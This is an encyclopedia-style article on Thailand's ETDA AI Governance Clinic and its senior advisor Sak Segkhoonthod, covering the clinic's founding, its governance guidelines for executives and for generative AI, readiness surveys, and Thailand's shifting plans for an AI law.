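# Sak Segkhoonthod and the AI Governance Clinic of Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency

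## How the clinic was set up, to November 2022

The AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) is a unit of the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a Thai public agency under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. ETDA opened it on 8 November 2022 to help Thai organisations with AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that an organisation or a state uses to direct how people build and use AI. The clinic gives advice, runs training, publishes guidance and maintains a network of Thai and foreign experts. ETDA later renamed it the AI Governance Center.

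Sak Segkhoonthod was a senior advisor at ETDA when the clinic opened. He explained its mission at the launch and has often spoken for it since. Thais go by their first names, so the press calls him Sak.

### Why an agency for electronic transactions took up AI

ETDA deals with contracts, payments, signatures and filings completed by computer instead of on paper. Its governing statute, in the English translation by ETDA (2019), gives it the objective of promoting and supporting electronic transactions and commerce in Thailand. It took on regulatory duties at about the same time. Surangkana Wayuparb, then the agency's chief executive, explained in The Nation's *ETDA embraces regulator role* that a new Electronic Transactions Act would have ETDA regulate businesses in the field, certify standards and act as secretariat to the Electronic Transactions Committee. ETDA therefore both promoted digital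 trade and helped regulate it by the time it opened the clinic.

The agency gave two reasons for moving into AI. Chaichana Mitrpant, its executive director in 2022, said in The Story Thailand's *ETDA to launch Thailand's first AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) on Nov 8* (2022) that AI had already entered work, business, education, finance, health and electronic transactions. An agency responsible for safe transactions therefore had to prepare for the AI used in them. The other reason was to build confidence. *AI Governance Clinic (AIGC)*, on the government web portal Thailand.go.th, links AI governance to secure, reliable transactions and, in the long term, to the confidence of foreign investors. The reasoning is that good governance lowers the risk of harm from an AI system, that people and firms then trust transactions that involve it, and that this trust attracts investment.

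The second reason is commercial and fits the agency well, but the first is much broader. If any transaction that involves AI is ETDA's concern, then so are transactions in hospitals, banks and schools, which already answer to other authorities. This is probably why the clinic began work with two departments of the health ministry rather than alone.

ETDA's staff had prepared for the clinic by studying foreign laws, standards and guidelines on AI, according to The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector* (2022), and its training arm, the Academy of Digital Transformation, had held webinars with Thai and foreign speakers and published a monthly series of e-books for general readers. ETDA also had two studies under way with the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre. One surveyed the AI standards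 that Thailand might adopt. The other looked at how to assess AI-based computer programs. Its aim, according to NECTEC's *ETDA to launch Thailand's first AI Governance Clinic (AIGC)* (2022), was to raise the capacity of Thai entrepreneurs in line with international standards.

### Sak's career before the clinic

Sak trained as an engineer and took a doctorate in electronic systems engineering at Essex University in 1997. The International Institute of Communications' speaker profile, *Sak Segkhoonthod (Dr)*, outlines his career. He started as a researcher in NECTEC's network technology laboratory. In 2000 he played a key part in establishing Government Information Technology Services, and he became its director in 2005. In 2012 he became the first chief executive of the Electronic Government Agency, which became the Digital Government Development Agency (DGA) in 2018. He also advised the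 ASEAN CIO Association on digital transformation, and his title at ETDA is Senior Advisor (Digital Transformation). He has worked more on getting government offices to adopt new systems than on law or AI research.

Sak's interest in how the state should handle AI predates the clinic by at least three years. He was executive editor of a handbook by ชูศรี, น้อยมณี and พันธุ์สิน (2019), *เทคโนโลยีปัญญาประดิษฐ์สำหรับการบริหารงานและการบริการภาครัฐ* (English title "AI for Government Administration and Services"), of which DGA printed 300 copies in November 2019. The book was meant mainly to persuade Thai agencies to use AI. It explains the technology, surveys other countries' AI strategies, collects examples from government work and ends with recommendations.

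Several of those recommendations anticipate the clinic. The handbook advises agencies to train AI systems carefully and keep checking them for bias, to design them so that someone can trace the reasons for a decision, and to keep them under human supervision. Agencies should also prepare their officials to work alongside AI and protect security and privacy. The handbook recommends that the government draw up a set of "Thailand's AI Principles" with every sector taking part, and that public bodies, because they lack experience with AI, seek out experts to advise them on their projects. Three years later, providing such advice was one of the clinic's functions. It is hard to tell how much of the handbook came from Sak personally, since three other people wrote the text and a committee of outside experts reviewed it, but as executive editor he had at least endorsed its recommendations.

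### National policy by 2022

Thailand's cabinet approved an AI ethics guideline in 2021. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks national AI policies, lists a National AI Committee, a national AI plan and the clinic in its timeline for 2022. The prime minister chairs the committee, and two ministries support it, according to UNESCO's *AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). One is the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation, for which NECTEC does secretariat work. The other is the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, ETDA's parent. The partnership between ETDA and NECTEC thus joined the two sides of government that were already responsible for AI policy.

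In July 2022, the cabinet approved the Thailand National AI Strategy and Action Plan, which covers 2022 to 2027. Leesa-nguansuk (2022), in *E-commerce unit to build AI framework*, presented the clinic as following from that approval. One of the plan's strategies calls for adopting AI together with governance, laws and regulations, so that users recognise their social responsibility. An official entry from July 2025, the OECD's *AI Governance Center* (2025), also traces the clinic's founding to the plan. It describes a wider purpose than ETDA announced in 2022, covering bias, privacy risks and gaps in transparency wherever Thai organisations adopt AI.

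ETDA could also point to Thailand's rank of 59th out of 160 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index for 2021, which the British firm Oxford Insights produced with Canada's International Development Research Centre. The Story Thailand gave the country's "AI governance score" as 52.63, against a world average of 47.42. This is probably the overall score, because the same article puts Thailand below the world average for governance and ethics. On this measure, the country was better prepared to use AI than to control it. The low score for governance and ethics is weak evidence that AI had harmed anyone in Thailand, and the article cites no such case. But it gave ETDA a specific weakness to address, and the article uses it to argue for guarding against risks in virtually every industry.

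### The launch of 8 November 2022

ETDA opened the clinic at an afternoon event called "Building Trust and Partnership in AI Governance", which it planned to broadcast live on Facebook. Chaichana called the clinic the first of its kind in Thailand. He had spent 3 November, the day of the public announcement, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he discussed AI governance with the law professor Christian Djeffal. According to TUM's *Fireside Chat on AI Governance*, they talked about the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European Union rules to shape practice far outside Europe, and about ways to connect research with policy work. Both subjects mattered to ETDA, which wanted a framework in line with international standards and was about to ask foreign academics for help with it.

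At the launch, ETDA signed a memorandum of understanding with three Thai partners: NECTEC and two departments of the Ministry of Public Health, the Department of Medical Services and the Department of Health Service Support. The four bodies agreed to develop AI governance together and exchange knowledge about AI innovations. Medicine came first, though accounts of the scope differ slightly. The announcement of 3 November described a governance framework for the medical sector, while the report on the day of the launch described a national framework as well as policy guidelines for medicine.

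The stated reason for starting with health was that Thai medicine increasingly used AI to diagnose, screen and treat patients. The 2019 handbook had already given the example of Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, which used AI to diagnose diabetes. The choice of partners suggests that health also suited a new unit with no powers of its own, because the two departments could carry its guidance into hospitals and clinics. ETDA did not give this as a reason.

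The announcement listed Sak for a special lecture, "The Need for Thailand's AI Governance: Why, What and How?", on the background to AI and the clinic's role in aligning AI use with international governance standards. It also named him as moderator of a panel on AI in medicine, its risks and the need for rules. The speakers were to be Nawanan Theera-Ampornpunt, a specialist in clinical informatics at Ramathibodi Hospital's medical faculty; Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, a retina specialist at Rajavithi; and Urs Gasser, a scholar of internet governance and a dean at TUM. The clinic would use much the same mix of doctors who knew Thai hospitals and foreign governance experts for its own advice.

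### The four missions

Sak told the launch audience that the clinic would work in four areas. The first was a framework for AI governance in electronic transactions that would suit Thailand and agree with international standards. In practice, this began with the medical guidelines under the memorandum and the studies that ETDA and NECTEC already had in hand. The clinic would also survey how prepared Thailand was for AI governance, and the government could use the results to plan future legislation, standards and guidelines.

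The wording of this mission ties the clinic to ETDA's legal remit, though somewhat awkwardly, because a computer program that reads retinal scans is not an electronic transaction in the ordinary sense. ETDA makes the connection on its page about the clinic by referring to electronic transactions "in every sector", a phrase broad enough to include hospitals.

The second area was advice. Public agencies, private organisations and interested businesses could bring the clinic questions about AI policy and governance. Sak's third area was knowledge. The clinic would produce and distribute information and research on the responsible use of AI, and train people through ETDA's academy. This work led to the clinic's guideline for executives in 2023. The fourth area was a network of experts in Thailand and abroad who would exchange research and experience.

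None of the four involves inspecting anyone or imposing a penalty. Officials were working on draft AI laws in 2022 and 2023, but the clinic's own instruments were soft law, meaning guidelines and recommendations with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Its influence would therefore depend on whether hospitals, companies and ministries valued its advice, so it mattered a good deal who gave it.

### The advisory panel and the expert fellows

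Sak called the network of experts the clinic's strength. According to The Story Thailand, he said its members knew international AI standards and had worked in the fields the clinic focused on, including healthcare, finance, business and education. They would act as consultants through an International Policy Advisory Panel (IPAP). He argued that their help would let the clinic cover both technology and governance while taking account of users' rights. The argument makes sense for an agency whose own expertise lay in electronic transactions. Sak was describing a plan on the clinic's first day, before the panel had produced any results.

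ETDA now divides the experts into two groups, a panel and the expert fellows. The panel recommends what the clinic should do about governance, publications, training and international contacts. The fellows conduct and publish policy and technical research, develop courses, promote awareness of AI governance and provide consultation. Sak is one of the fellows.

The membership reflects this division. In December 2025 ETDA listed nine people on the panel, seven of them with posts at institutions abroad, including in Munich, Zurich, Oslo, New York and Waikato in New Zealand. One is Kerstin Vokinger, a professor of both law and medicine at the University of Zurich. The two Thai members are Nawanan, from the launch panel, and Rom Hiranpruk, who sits on the supervisory board of the national cyber security agency. The 21 fellows come from Thai universities, law, medicine, state research and business,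 and include a lawyer at the Supreme Administrative Court, a medical AI researcher at Siriraj Hospital and an AI specialist from the technology arm of Kasikornbank. The membership may have been different in November 2022, but on this list the panel mainly provides knowledge of foreign practice, and the fellows mainly adapt it to Thai law and organisations.

Gasser has been the most visible of the foreign members. ETDA named him as the panel's chair in June 2026, in Thailand4's *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026). He also led a meeting with the fellows and Sak. Thai and foreign experts exchanged views on AI governance there, according to OpenGov Asia's *Thailand Transforming Governance with AI*. Gasser and Vokinger, another panel member, also spoke to Thai regulators, hospital leaders and physicians during a digital healthcare course that the clinic co-hosted.

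Urs Gasser's connection with the clinic goes back to its design. TUM's *Prof. Urs Gasser takes part in the AI Executive Program Digital Healthcare* credits Digital Asia Hub Thailand, a partner organisation, with incubating the clinic. TUM's *Insights from Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand* describes the clinic as a joint design with ETDA and the Hub, and announces a short essay by Gasser and Constanze Albrecht on their first lessons from incubating it. ETDA's announcement referred only to partners "both in Thailand and overseas". The Hub did not sign the memorandum of November 2022, so the list of signatories understates the foreign contribution to the clinic's design.

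The notice relates the essay to a general problem. Governments and other bodies have issued many AI ethics principles and governance frameworks, but abstract principles are difficult to put into practice, especially across very different settings and where money and staff are short. Thailand had this problem in 2022. The cabinet had approved an ethics guideline the year before, but a hospital director who read it would still have had to work out whom to put in charge of an AI system, what to check before buying one and what to do when it made a mistake.

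## The first guidelines, advice and training, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 the clinic published its AI Governance Guideline for Executives, which turned the 2021 ethics guideline into tasks for managers. Few Thai organisations had put the ethics guideline into practice, according to the OECD's listing *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), and ETDA wanted a simpler, more practical guide that leaders could follow voluntarily.

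The clinic's advisory panel discussed a complete draft at its second meeting, paying particular attention to digital healthcare. Gasser chaired the meeting, and Sak gave his views as an ETDA consultant, according to OpenGov Asia's *Collaborative Discussions on AI Governance in Thailand*. NECTEC, the Department of Medical Services and the Office of the Civil Service Commission also took part.

### The executive guideline

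The guideline has three parts: governance structure, strategy and operation. The first covers who is in charge. *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, an English slide version from ETDA, recommends that each organisation set up an AI governance council. The council should include at least one top executive with the authority to set direction and provide resources, along with people from the legal or compliance, business and technical teams. Regulators or outside specialists can join if needed. An organisation that already has an ethics board or risk committee can give that body the job instead.

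The council sets AI policy, monitors whether systems perform as intended and stay within the law, and evaluates the overall results. ETDA separates this strategic level from an implementation level, where staff prepare data, build and test models, deploy them and keep them secure. Both levels need training, and the suggested topics include project management, machine learning and legal liability.

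In the second part, on strategy, managers first identify where AI could add value and rank the possible uses by importance and readiness. They then plan the data they will need, draw up a roadmap and build a prototype. They also assess risks such as cyber attack, loss of privacy, discrimination, poor data, breaches of the law and damage to the organisation's reputation. ETDA points to the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 for how to do this.

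Managers must also decide how much control people keep. With a human "in the loop", the AI only recommends and a person makes every decision. ETDA's example is a system that helps doctors diagnose disease. With a human "over the loop", the AI acts on its own but someone can stop it, as with a camera system that inspects goods in a factory. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene, as with chatbots and product recommendations. The choice depends on the level of risk, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could repair it, and whether a person could feasibly step in.

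The third part, operation, covers an AI system from solution design through data preparation, model building, deployment, monitoring and evaluation to retirement. The council oversees every stage. The organisation should tell users when AI is in use, explain its limits and the consequences of its decisions, and give them a way to report errors. If users may switch the AI off, the organisation should explain how.

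### An illustration: a hospital buys an image-reading system

A hypothetical provincial hospital wants to buy software that marks possible lung disease on chest X-rays. The details below apply the guideline's general instructions to its case.

The hospital director first forms a council with the head of radiology, the IT manager and a lawyer, and invites a radiologist from another hospital as an outside specialist. This council decides whether to buy the software. The radiology and IT staff run its trial and later operate it.

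The council then sets its strategy, deciding that the software should get urgent X-rays to a radiologist sooner. It has staff test the product on the hospital's own past X-rays, because software that works well elsewhere may do worse with different machines or patients. The lawyer checks where the vendor will store patients' images. Since a missed tumour can be fatal, the council keeps a human in the loop, so the software only flags images and a radiologist makes each diagnosis.

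Once the software is in use, staff record missed cases and false alarms and report them to the council. The hospital tells patients that AI helps read their X-rays, and doctors can report errors. If accuracy falls after the hospital replaces its X-ray machines, the council can have the vendor correct the software or retire it.

The guideline specifies who is responsible and which kinds of risk to consider, but the hospital has to decide the harder technical questions, such as how many missed cases are too many and how many X-rays a fair trial needs. Its life cycle suits an organisation that builds its own AI better than one that buys a finished product and cannot see how the vendor trained it. A hospital with nobody able to test such software would still need expert help, which the clinic had set out to provide.

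### Meetings, advice and training

ETDA began promoting the guideline in August 2023. It invited representatives of health, finance and government to discuss how to use the guideline and what laws and rules each sector might later need, according to DataGuidance's *Thailand*, which summarises ETDA's press release of 28 August. OpenGov Asia (2023) reported more than 33 partners. ETDA also signed a memorandum with Mahidol University, which has a large medical school, to pilot the guideline in medicine.

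On 20 September 2023, Sak and experts from the clinic taught a session on AI governance at Mahidol's faculty of information and communication technology, together with consultants from Frontis, a private firm. The session was part of a course for leaders that the faculty ran with ETDA under a project on AI-based medical diagnosis (ICT Mahidol, 2023). OpenGov Asia (2023) reported that participants attended lectures and then used the clinic's tools to assess readiness, describe a proposed use and rate its risks in cases from several university departments. This tested whether managers could follow the method, which is much easier than measuring a medical AI system's errors over a year of use under the guideline.

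The clinic also worked with companies. ETDA lists advice and training for Thai Life Insurance and a "train the trainer" course for SCG, a large Thai industrial group. The course prepared SCG's own trainers to teach AI governance, which let the small clinic reach more employees than it could have taught directly. ETDA also lists talks for banks, Chulalongkorn University's medical faculty and senior administrators at Silpakorn University. It gives no dates for this work, but the list seems to run from newest to oldest. The two company projects appear below a 2024 agreement with South Korea's AI Industry Cluster Agency, so they probably took place in 2024 or earlier.

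Sak continued to present the guideline to businesses. In June 2024 he warned them that using AI without checks carried risks, according to The Reporter Asia's *ETDA Promotes Ethical AI Use in Thailand* (2024).

The largest figure for this activity comes from Thailand's own entry in the OECD database, which reports that training and knowledge sharing reached more than 20,000 participants in 2024. The entry names two courses, the AI Executive Program and the AI Change Agent Program, but does not give attendance for either. "Knowledge sharing" could include anyone who watched a public talk. The figure shows that the unit had a wide audience by 2024, but it is weak evidence of how many people learned to assess an AI system.

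### The generative AI guideline

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a user's instructions. The executive guideline was general enough to cover it, but staff could now open a chatbot without any project, budget or prototype for a council to review. ETDA's second guideline, the *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* by Segkhoonthod, Lamlert and colleagues (2024), dealt with this kind of use. The digital economy minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, presented it to the public, according to The Phuket News' *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines* (1 November 2024).

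The guideline describes eight limits of the technology, each with an example. In one, a chatbot recommends shares in a company that does not exist. In another, it suggests antacids to a patient whose stomach pain comes from the pancreas. In a third, a teacher has AI mark essays and cannot explain the scores. Other limits include weak judgement, bias, inconsistent answers, a lack of personal experience and out-of-date information, although the guideline notes that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini had already begun to draw on the internet.

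A list of 12 risks follows, taken from a NIST document of April 2024. Several concern what the AI produces: convincing falsehoods, violent advice, obscene material, toxic or biased content, and text or images that infringe someone's rights. Others involve leaks of personal data, cyber attacks, disinformation, and people trusting the AI too much or too little. The list also covers help with making chemical or nuclear weapons, the energy used to train models, and unchecked components from outside suppliers. An ordinary Thai company will worry about some of these far more than others, so the authors advise each organisation to judge how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do.

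The guideline offers nine controls:

- a governance framework that makes clear who is responsible
- regular checks against the law
- training in ethical use
- human oversight
- cooperation between departments
- rules for data
- monitoring, with feedback from users
- checks on outside products
- cyber security

Two worked cases show how to match controls to risks. In one, a company's personnel chatbot invents staff benefits and reveals one employee's personal data to another. The company adds a button for reporting bad answers, uses the reports to improve the system, and restricts which data the chatbot can reach. In the other, a bank uses AI to write credit card advertisements. The drafts may misstate the card's benefits, leave out conditions or copy someone else's advertisement, so an employee must check each one and accept or reject it. The bank also reviews copyright law and the AI provider's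 terms.

The personnel case differs from the first guideline, which gave chatbots as an example of AI that could run with no human able to intervene. By late 2024, the clinic's staff described a chatbot that needed supervision.

How much an organisation must understand depends on how it obtains its AI. An "adopter" uses a finished product, such as Microsoft's Copilot. A "customizer" connects an existing model to its own documents or trains it further on its own data, and a "maker" builds a model from scratch. This distinction makes the second guideline more useful to buyers than the first. The second guideline also returns to the earlier three parts and adds specific duties for generative AI, such as having users check an answer before relying on it and report mistakes to their supervisor.

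Both guidelines are soft law. The second guideline states explicitly that ignoring it, or adopting only parts of it, breaks no law. It also describes its advice as a broad framework that each organisation must supplement with its own analysis.

The second guideline lists six people who prepared it. Sak is first, as senior advisor to ETDA, followed by Rojana Lamlert, as head of the AIGC team. The list does not show who wrote which part. ETDA's English slides for the executive guideline credit only the "AIGC team", so the evidence for Sak's part in that guideline is that he contributed to the panel's discussion of the draft and later taught the guideline.

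### From "Clinic" to "Center"

The credits in the generative AI guideline use the name "AI Governance Center", so the English name had changed by October 2024. It changed gradually: OpenGov Asia had already used both "Clinic" and "Centre" in September 2023, and the press was still using both in late 2024. ETDA may have changed the English name to match the Thai one, which already contained the word for "centre", without founding anything new. The brochure for ETDA's *AI Change Agent Program* pairs that Thai name with the English "AI Governance Clinic". The Bangkok Post described Sak as senior advisor at the "AI Governance Centre" and quoted him saying that AI offers more benefits than risks but needs careful use.

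### The readiness survey of 2024

ETDA and the National Science and Technology Development Agency, NECTEC's parent body, surveyed Thai organisations in 2023 and again in 2024 on their use of AI. For the second survey they approached 3,758 public and private organisations in ten sectors, from farming to finance. About 580, or 15 per cent, answered, and 31 took part in focus groups. ETDA's *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024) dates the fieldwork to July and August, while the Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms* extends it to September.

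| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that answered | 565 | 580 |
| Already using AI | 15.2% | 17.8% |
| Planning to use AI | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| No need for AI at present | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| Average readiness of those using AI | 45.3% | 55.1% |

Plans grew much faster than use. Use rose by 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance even if both samples were random. They probably were not, since organisations interested in AI had more reason to reply.

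The readiness score is based on 29 questions about strategy, data, staff, technology and governance, and covers only organisations already using AI. In 2024 it covered 103. They averaged 55.1 per cent, which put them in the second of four bands, "aware", and scored 46.9 per cent for governance alone. Only 16.5 per cent, or about 17 organisations, had built AI ethics principles into their operations. About 14 per cent had a system for hearing from people affected by their AI, which the executive guideline recommends.

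None of these figures measures the centre's effect. The published results do not compare organisations the centre had advised with others, and different groups answered in each year. Interest in AI was rising for reasons unrelated to ETDA, including the spread of ChatGPT and similar products. The ethics question was about Thailand's national principles, which predate the clinic, and the generative AI guideline came out after the fieldwork ended.

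The survey is more useful for showing what organisations still lacked. In medicine, where the clinic had started, the researchers found no adequate measures for testing AI on Thai patients and no clear lines of responsibility. They also found that hospital executives changed posts so often that AI projects lost continuity. A governance council could help with responsibility and continuity if it outlasted the executive who set it up. Testing would take data and specialists that few hospitals could assemble alone.

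### Concerns at the Bangkok roundtable

Some of the same problems had come up in Bangkok on 9 May 2024, when AI Singapore, a national research programme, brought together people from industry, government and universities. Google's charitable arm paid for the event, according to *ASEAN Regional AI Governance Roundtable (Bangkok, Thailand)* (Orlowski, 2024). The full account, *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1* by Orlowski, names no participants, so it is unclear how well they represented Thai opinion or whether anyone from ETDA attended.

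They mainly feared that Thailand would copy European law. It had modelled its 2019 data protection act closely on the EU's, and a draft decree on AI seemed to be following EU law too. One participant thought Thailand was acting like a rich country before it had become one. The clinic's guidelines also borrow from foreign frameworks, but they largely avoid this danger because Thai organisations can drop whatever does not suit them.

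Participants also doubted that the state had the will or the staff to enforce new rules. Voluntary guidance does little to solve this problem, because careless companies can ignore it, and those most willing to attend a course on AI governance may need it least.

Another worry was that large firms and a few sectors would adopt AI while everyone else fell behind. The executive guideline lets organisations adapt a council to their size, but even the minimum membership assumes separate legal, business and technical staff. Many small firms have none of these. A guideline also could not supply internet connections or digitise the paper records that some Thai hospitals still kept.

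The guidelines do more to address trust. Participants expected doctors to resist AI until others had shown that it worked, and patients to prefer a human even to a more accurate machine. Keeping the doctor in charge of the diagnosis and telling patients when AI is involved respond to these concerns. But keeping the doctor in charge may also slow the adoption participants hoped for, since a doctor who must check every result saves less time.

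The roundtable did not settle whether Thailand needed a law specifically for AI or should strengthen the rules it already had in each sector.

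## What Sak said about an AI law, 2024 to 2025

Thai officials had written two drafts of an AI law, in 2022 and 2023, but neither had become law when the roundtable met in May 2024. In November 2024 Sak expected Thailand to wait years for an AI law, and by June 2025 he was saying that the country needed one.

### The drafts of 2022 and 2023

The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), a government policy office, wrote the first draft and put it out for comment in October 2022, a month before the clinic opened. It was a royal decree, which the government could issue under the existing Electronic Transactions Act. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorted AI systems by the harm they could do and set stricter duties for the riskier ones.

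The decree would have banned systems that influence people subliminally, give them social scores, or identify them in public places in real time from their faces or other physical features, according to *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation* (2023), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Two Baker McKenzie lawyers, writing for DataGuidance, also list systems that exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children. High-risk AI, such as that in medical devices or self-driving vehicles, could have required registration before anyone offered it. Anyone who did business without a required registration would have risked criminal liability. Providers of chatbots and deepfakes would have had transparency duties. The decree would have exempted AI under certain regulators, such as the Bank of Thailand, if their own rules on transparency and fairness were at least as strict.

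ETDA published the second draft, an act to promote and support AI innovation, on 30 March 2023. It allowed two weeks for comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act*, and held another hearing on an updated version in mid-2023. The act would have set up testing centres, encouraged data sharing and required certain terms in AI contracts. Companies that registered with ETDA would have received benefits, including access to an "AI Clinic". Under the draft, regulators could also list systems that needed strict supervision, and ETDA could order a provider to correct poor service.

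Officials were still preparing stricter AI rules in the first half of 2024. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand gears up for stricter AI regulations, eyeing legal framework*, ONDE's secretary-general, Putchapong Nodthaisong, said a subcommittee would discuss the drafting by the end of May, with the aim of penalising breaches of AI ethics. In the same article, Pattaraphan Paiboon, a partner at Baker McKenzie, said comprehensive regulation might be premature because Thai businesses had only begun to use AI. She also noted that the government's roadmap called for an AI law by 2027.

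### "Four or five years"

Sak gave a much later date in an interview with MLex, a news service on regulation, at an AI conference in Gwangju, South Korea. Asked when Thailand would pass a framework law on AI, he answered, "I would say four or five years later." Yoo (2024) published the interview on 4 November in *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush* and called this the first definite estimate from a senior official with direct knowledge. Sak's estimate put the law in 2028 or 2029, after the roadmap's deadline.

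The article gives two explanations for the delay, and only one comes from Sak. He pointed to a change in the global discussion of how to manage AI after generative AI surprised the world with its abilities. Yoo adds that the delay followed plans by Microsoft, Huawei and other companies to build data centres in Thailand. Sak welcomed those plans, calling Thailand "a perfect location" because Singapore had too little land and energy for new data centres, and he described the government as very positive about foreign technology companies. But none of his quoted remarks ties the delay to the investment. The headline links the two by their order in time, which is weak evidence that one caused the other.

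Yoo also paraphrases Sak as saying that Thailand had been close to adopting a law focused on regulation until a few months earlier. This probably overstates how far the work had progressed, since in the first half of 2024 a subcommittee had yet to discuss the drafting. The focus on regulation fits ONDE's decree better than ETDA's draft, which was mainly about promoting AI.

Sak described a growing set of guidelines in place of a law, on subjects such as redesigning jobs around AI, planning its adoption and buying it. Yoo lists the guideline on buying AI as already introduced, but the Bangkok Post reported in late 2024 that ETDA was still working on it.

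### Existing law and the risk of overregulation

Sak explained his caution more fully to the Bangkok Post. "The technology is rapidly evolving, and overregulating it could disrupt the ecosystem," he said, adding that Thailand might have an AI law "in the next few years". This is vaguer than his answer to MLex but consistent with it. Meanwhile, regulators in some fields, such as healthcare, were considering their own rules, and restrictions on children's use of AI were under discussion.

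He argued that Thailand had laws it could use in the meantime. If an AI system leaks personal data, the authorities can use the data protection law, and intellectual property law and the Computer Crime Act can cover other harms. These laws help most after something has gone wrong, when someone can identify a victim and a breach. None was written to make a hospital test a diagnostic system before using it. The Baker McKenzie lawyers in DataGuidance doubted that existing law was enough even for familiar problems. They wrote that a company that trains AI on material from the internet may struggle to establish a legal basis for using the personal data in it, and that copyright owners may struggle to enforce their rights.

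Sak thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. At a seminar that the Bangkok Post covered in late 2024, he called AI "the second era of digital transformation". The first was presumably the move from paper to computers, which he had worked on at the Electronic Government Agency. Most of the benefits he described to MLex were ones he expected in the future. For instance, AI tools could help Thais with foreign languages, which would matter to the tourist industry.

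His advice to organisations mostly followed the centre's two guidelines. He also told them to consider vendors whose terms and policies support AI governance and ethics. This is useful advice for the many organisations that buy AI they cannot inspect, although a vendor's written policy does not prove that its product performs well. The centre had received many questions about whether using ChatGPT and similar tools was legal and ethical, and Sak took these as a sign that organisations urgently needed a framework.

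ETDA planned to take its executive guideline to the cabinet, and the Bangkok Post reported that all government agencies would have to follow the national guidelines from 2025. The government was still preparing binding rules for agencies in 2026, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*.

### Working with every power

Sak wanted Thailand to stay open to all the countries competing over AI. "We don't discriminate," he told Yoo, naming the United States, China, South Korea and Japan as partners. He saw Thailand as a possible bridge between rich and developing countries, and between those closer to the United States and those closer to China. In Gwangju he signed the agreement with South Korea's AI Industry Cluster Agency, and he welcomed an October 2024 statement on digital cooperation by China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

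He told the seminar in Bangkok that Thailand wanted to help developing countries in the region adopt AI sustainably by setting up an AI training centre with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Thailand was due to host UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in June 2025. Under the plan, Thailand would have been teaching other countries about AI governance when, according to ETDA's survey, few of the Thai organisations using AI had built ethics principles into their work.

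### The return to legislation in 2025

Discussion of a law had resumed by the spring of 2025. Sak sat on a panel about technology policy that a Thai research policy office held with the Tech for Good Institute of Singapore, as Thailand4 reported on 1 April. The institute's *Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* says the speakers warned against burdensome rules and copying other countries. It says they also suggested sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. The summary attributes these views to the speakers as a group, so it is unclear which of them Sak expressed.

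On 2 May, six months after the MLex interview, ETDA presented principles for a new AI law. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), ETDA said it had modelled the earlier drafts on EU law and needed to revise them because Thai law and technology had changed. People at the Bangkok roundtable had worried about this dependence on Europe a year earlier.

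In June, Sak said that Thailand had relied on soft law, but that guidelines might not be enough as AI became more complex. He called the bill a "tool for shaping the future" and asked the public to take part in setting the rules, according to The Nation's *Thailand's AI bill prioritises responsible use and rights protection* (2025). Later that month, he said that Thailand needed an AI law to deal efficiently with the technology's effects, according to Leesa-Nguansuk's Bangkok Post article *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (2025). The article's introduction says the law is "urgently" needed, but the remarks it attributes to Sak do not include that word.

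In late 2024 Sak argued for waiting because of the speed of change, but in 2025 he cited the growing complexity of AI as a reason to legislate. The two arguments are compatible if the law is easy to update, and the draft principles partly allowed for this by leaving the lists of risky systems to regulators. In these interviews, Sak did not make that connection or explain why his emphasis changed.

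His estimate of the date may still prove right. Saying that a country needs a law does not predict when it will pass one, and ETDA was still consulting on a draft act in August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closed consultation on Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### Four tiers and up to 50 tools

The law was one part of a wider plan. ETDA proposed to promote AI governance at four levels, or tiers. Leesa-Nguansuk describes the first three, and The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*, which retells the Bangkok Post's report, adds the fourth:

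- cooperation with other countries, in line with UNESCO's principles
- sectoral regulators, meaning authorities that each supervise one field, such as banking or health
- practical tools and guidelines for organisations
- AI literacy for individuals

The centre had done most of its work on the third tier. Sak said ETDA planned to release "up to 50 guidelines or tools or checklists" to help organisations, on subjects including procurement, job redesign and readiness assessment. He gave no deadline in the article. The number is hard to judge, because a one-page checklist could count the same as a long guideline. Fifty documents might help a large bank with a compliance department, but a small firm would first need to know which two or three to read.

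### What the draft principles proposed

The principles combined the controls of ONDE's decree with the support for business in ETDA's act. They kept the risk-based framework, but where the decree had listed the banned systems, the principles left sectoral regulators to decide which AI in their fields was prohibited or high-risk. A central agency would coordinate the regulators and cover any field without one. ETDA reasoned that a health authority knows the dangers of medical AI better than a general AI office does.

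The hypothetical hospital uses software that flags lung disease on X-rays. If the health regulator listed such software as high-risk, the vendor would have to run a risk management system based on a recognised standard and report serious incidents. A foreign vendor would also have to appoint a legal representative in Thailand. The hospital would have to keep logs, have a person oversee the software, make sure the X-rays it feeds in are good enough, and notify patients whose rights or interests the results may affect.

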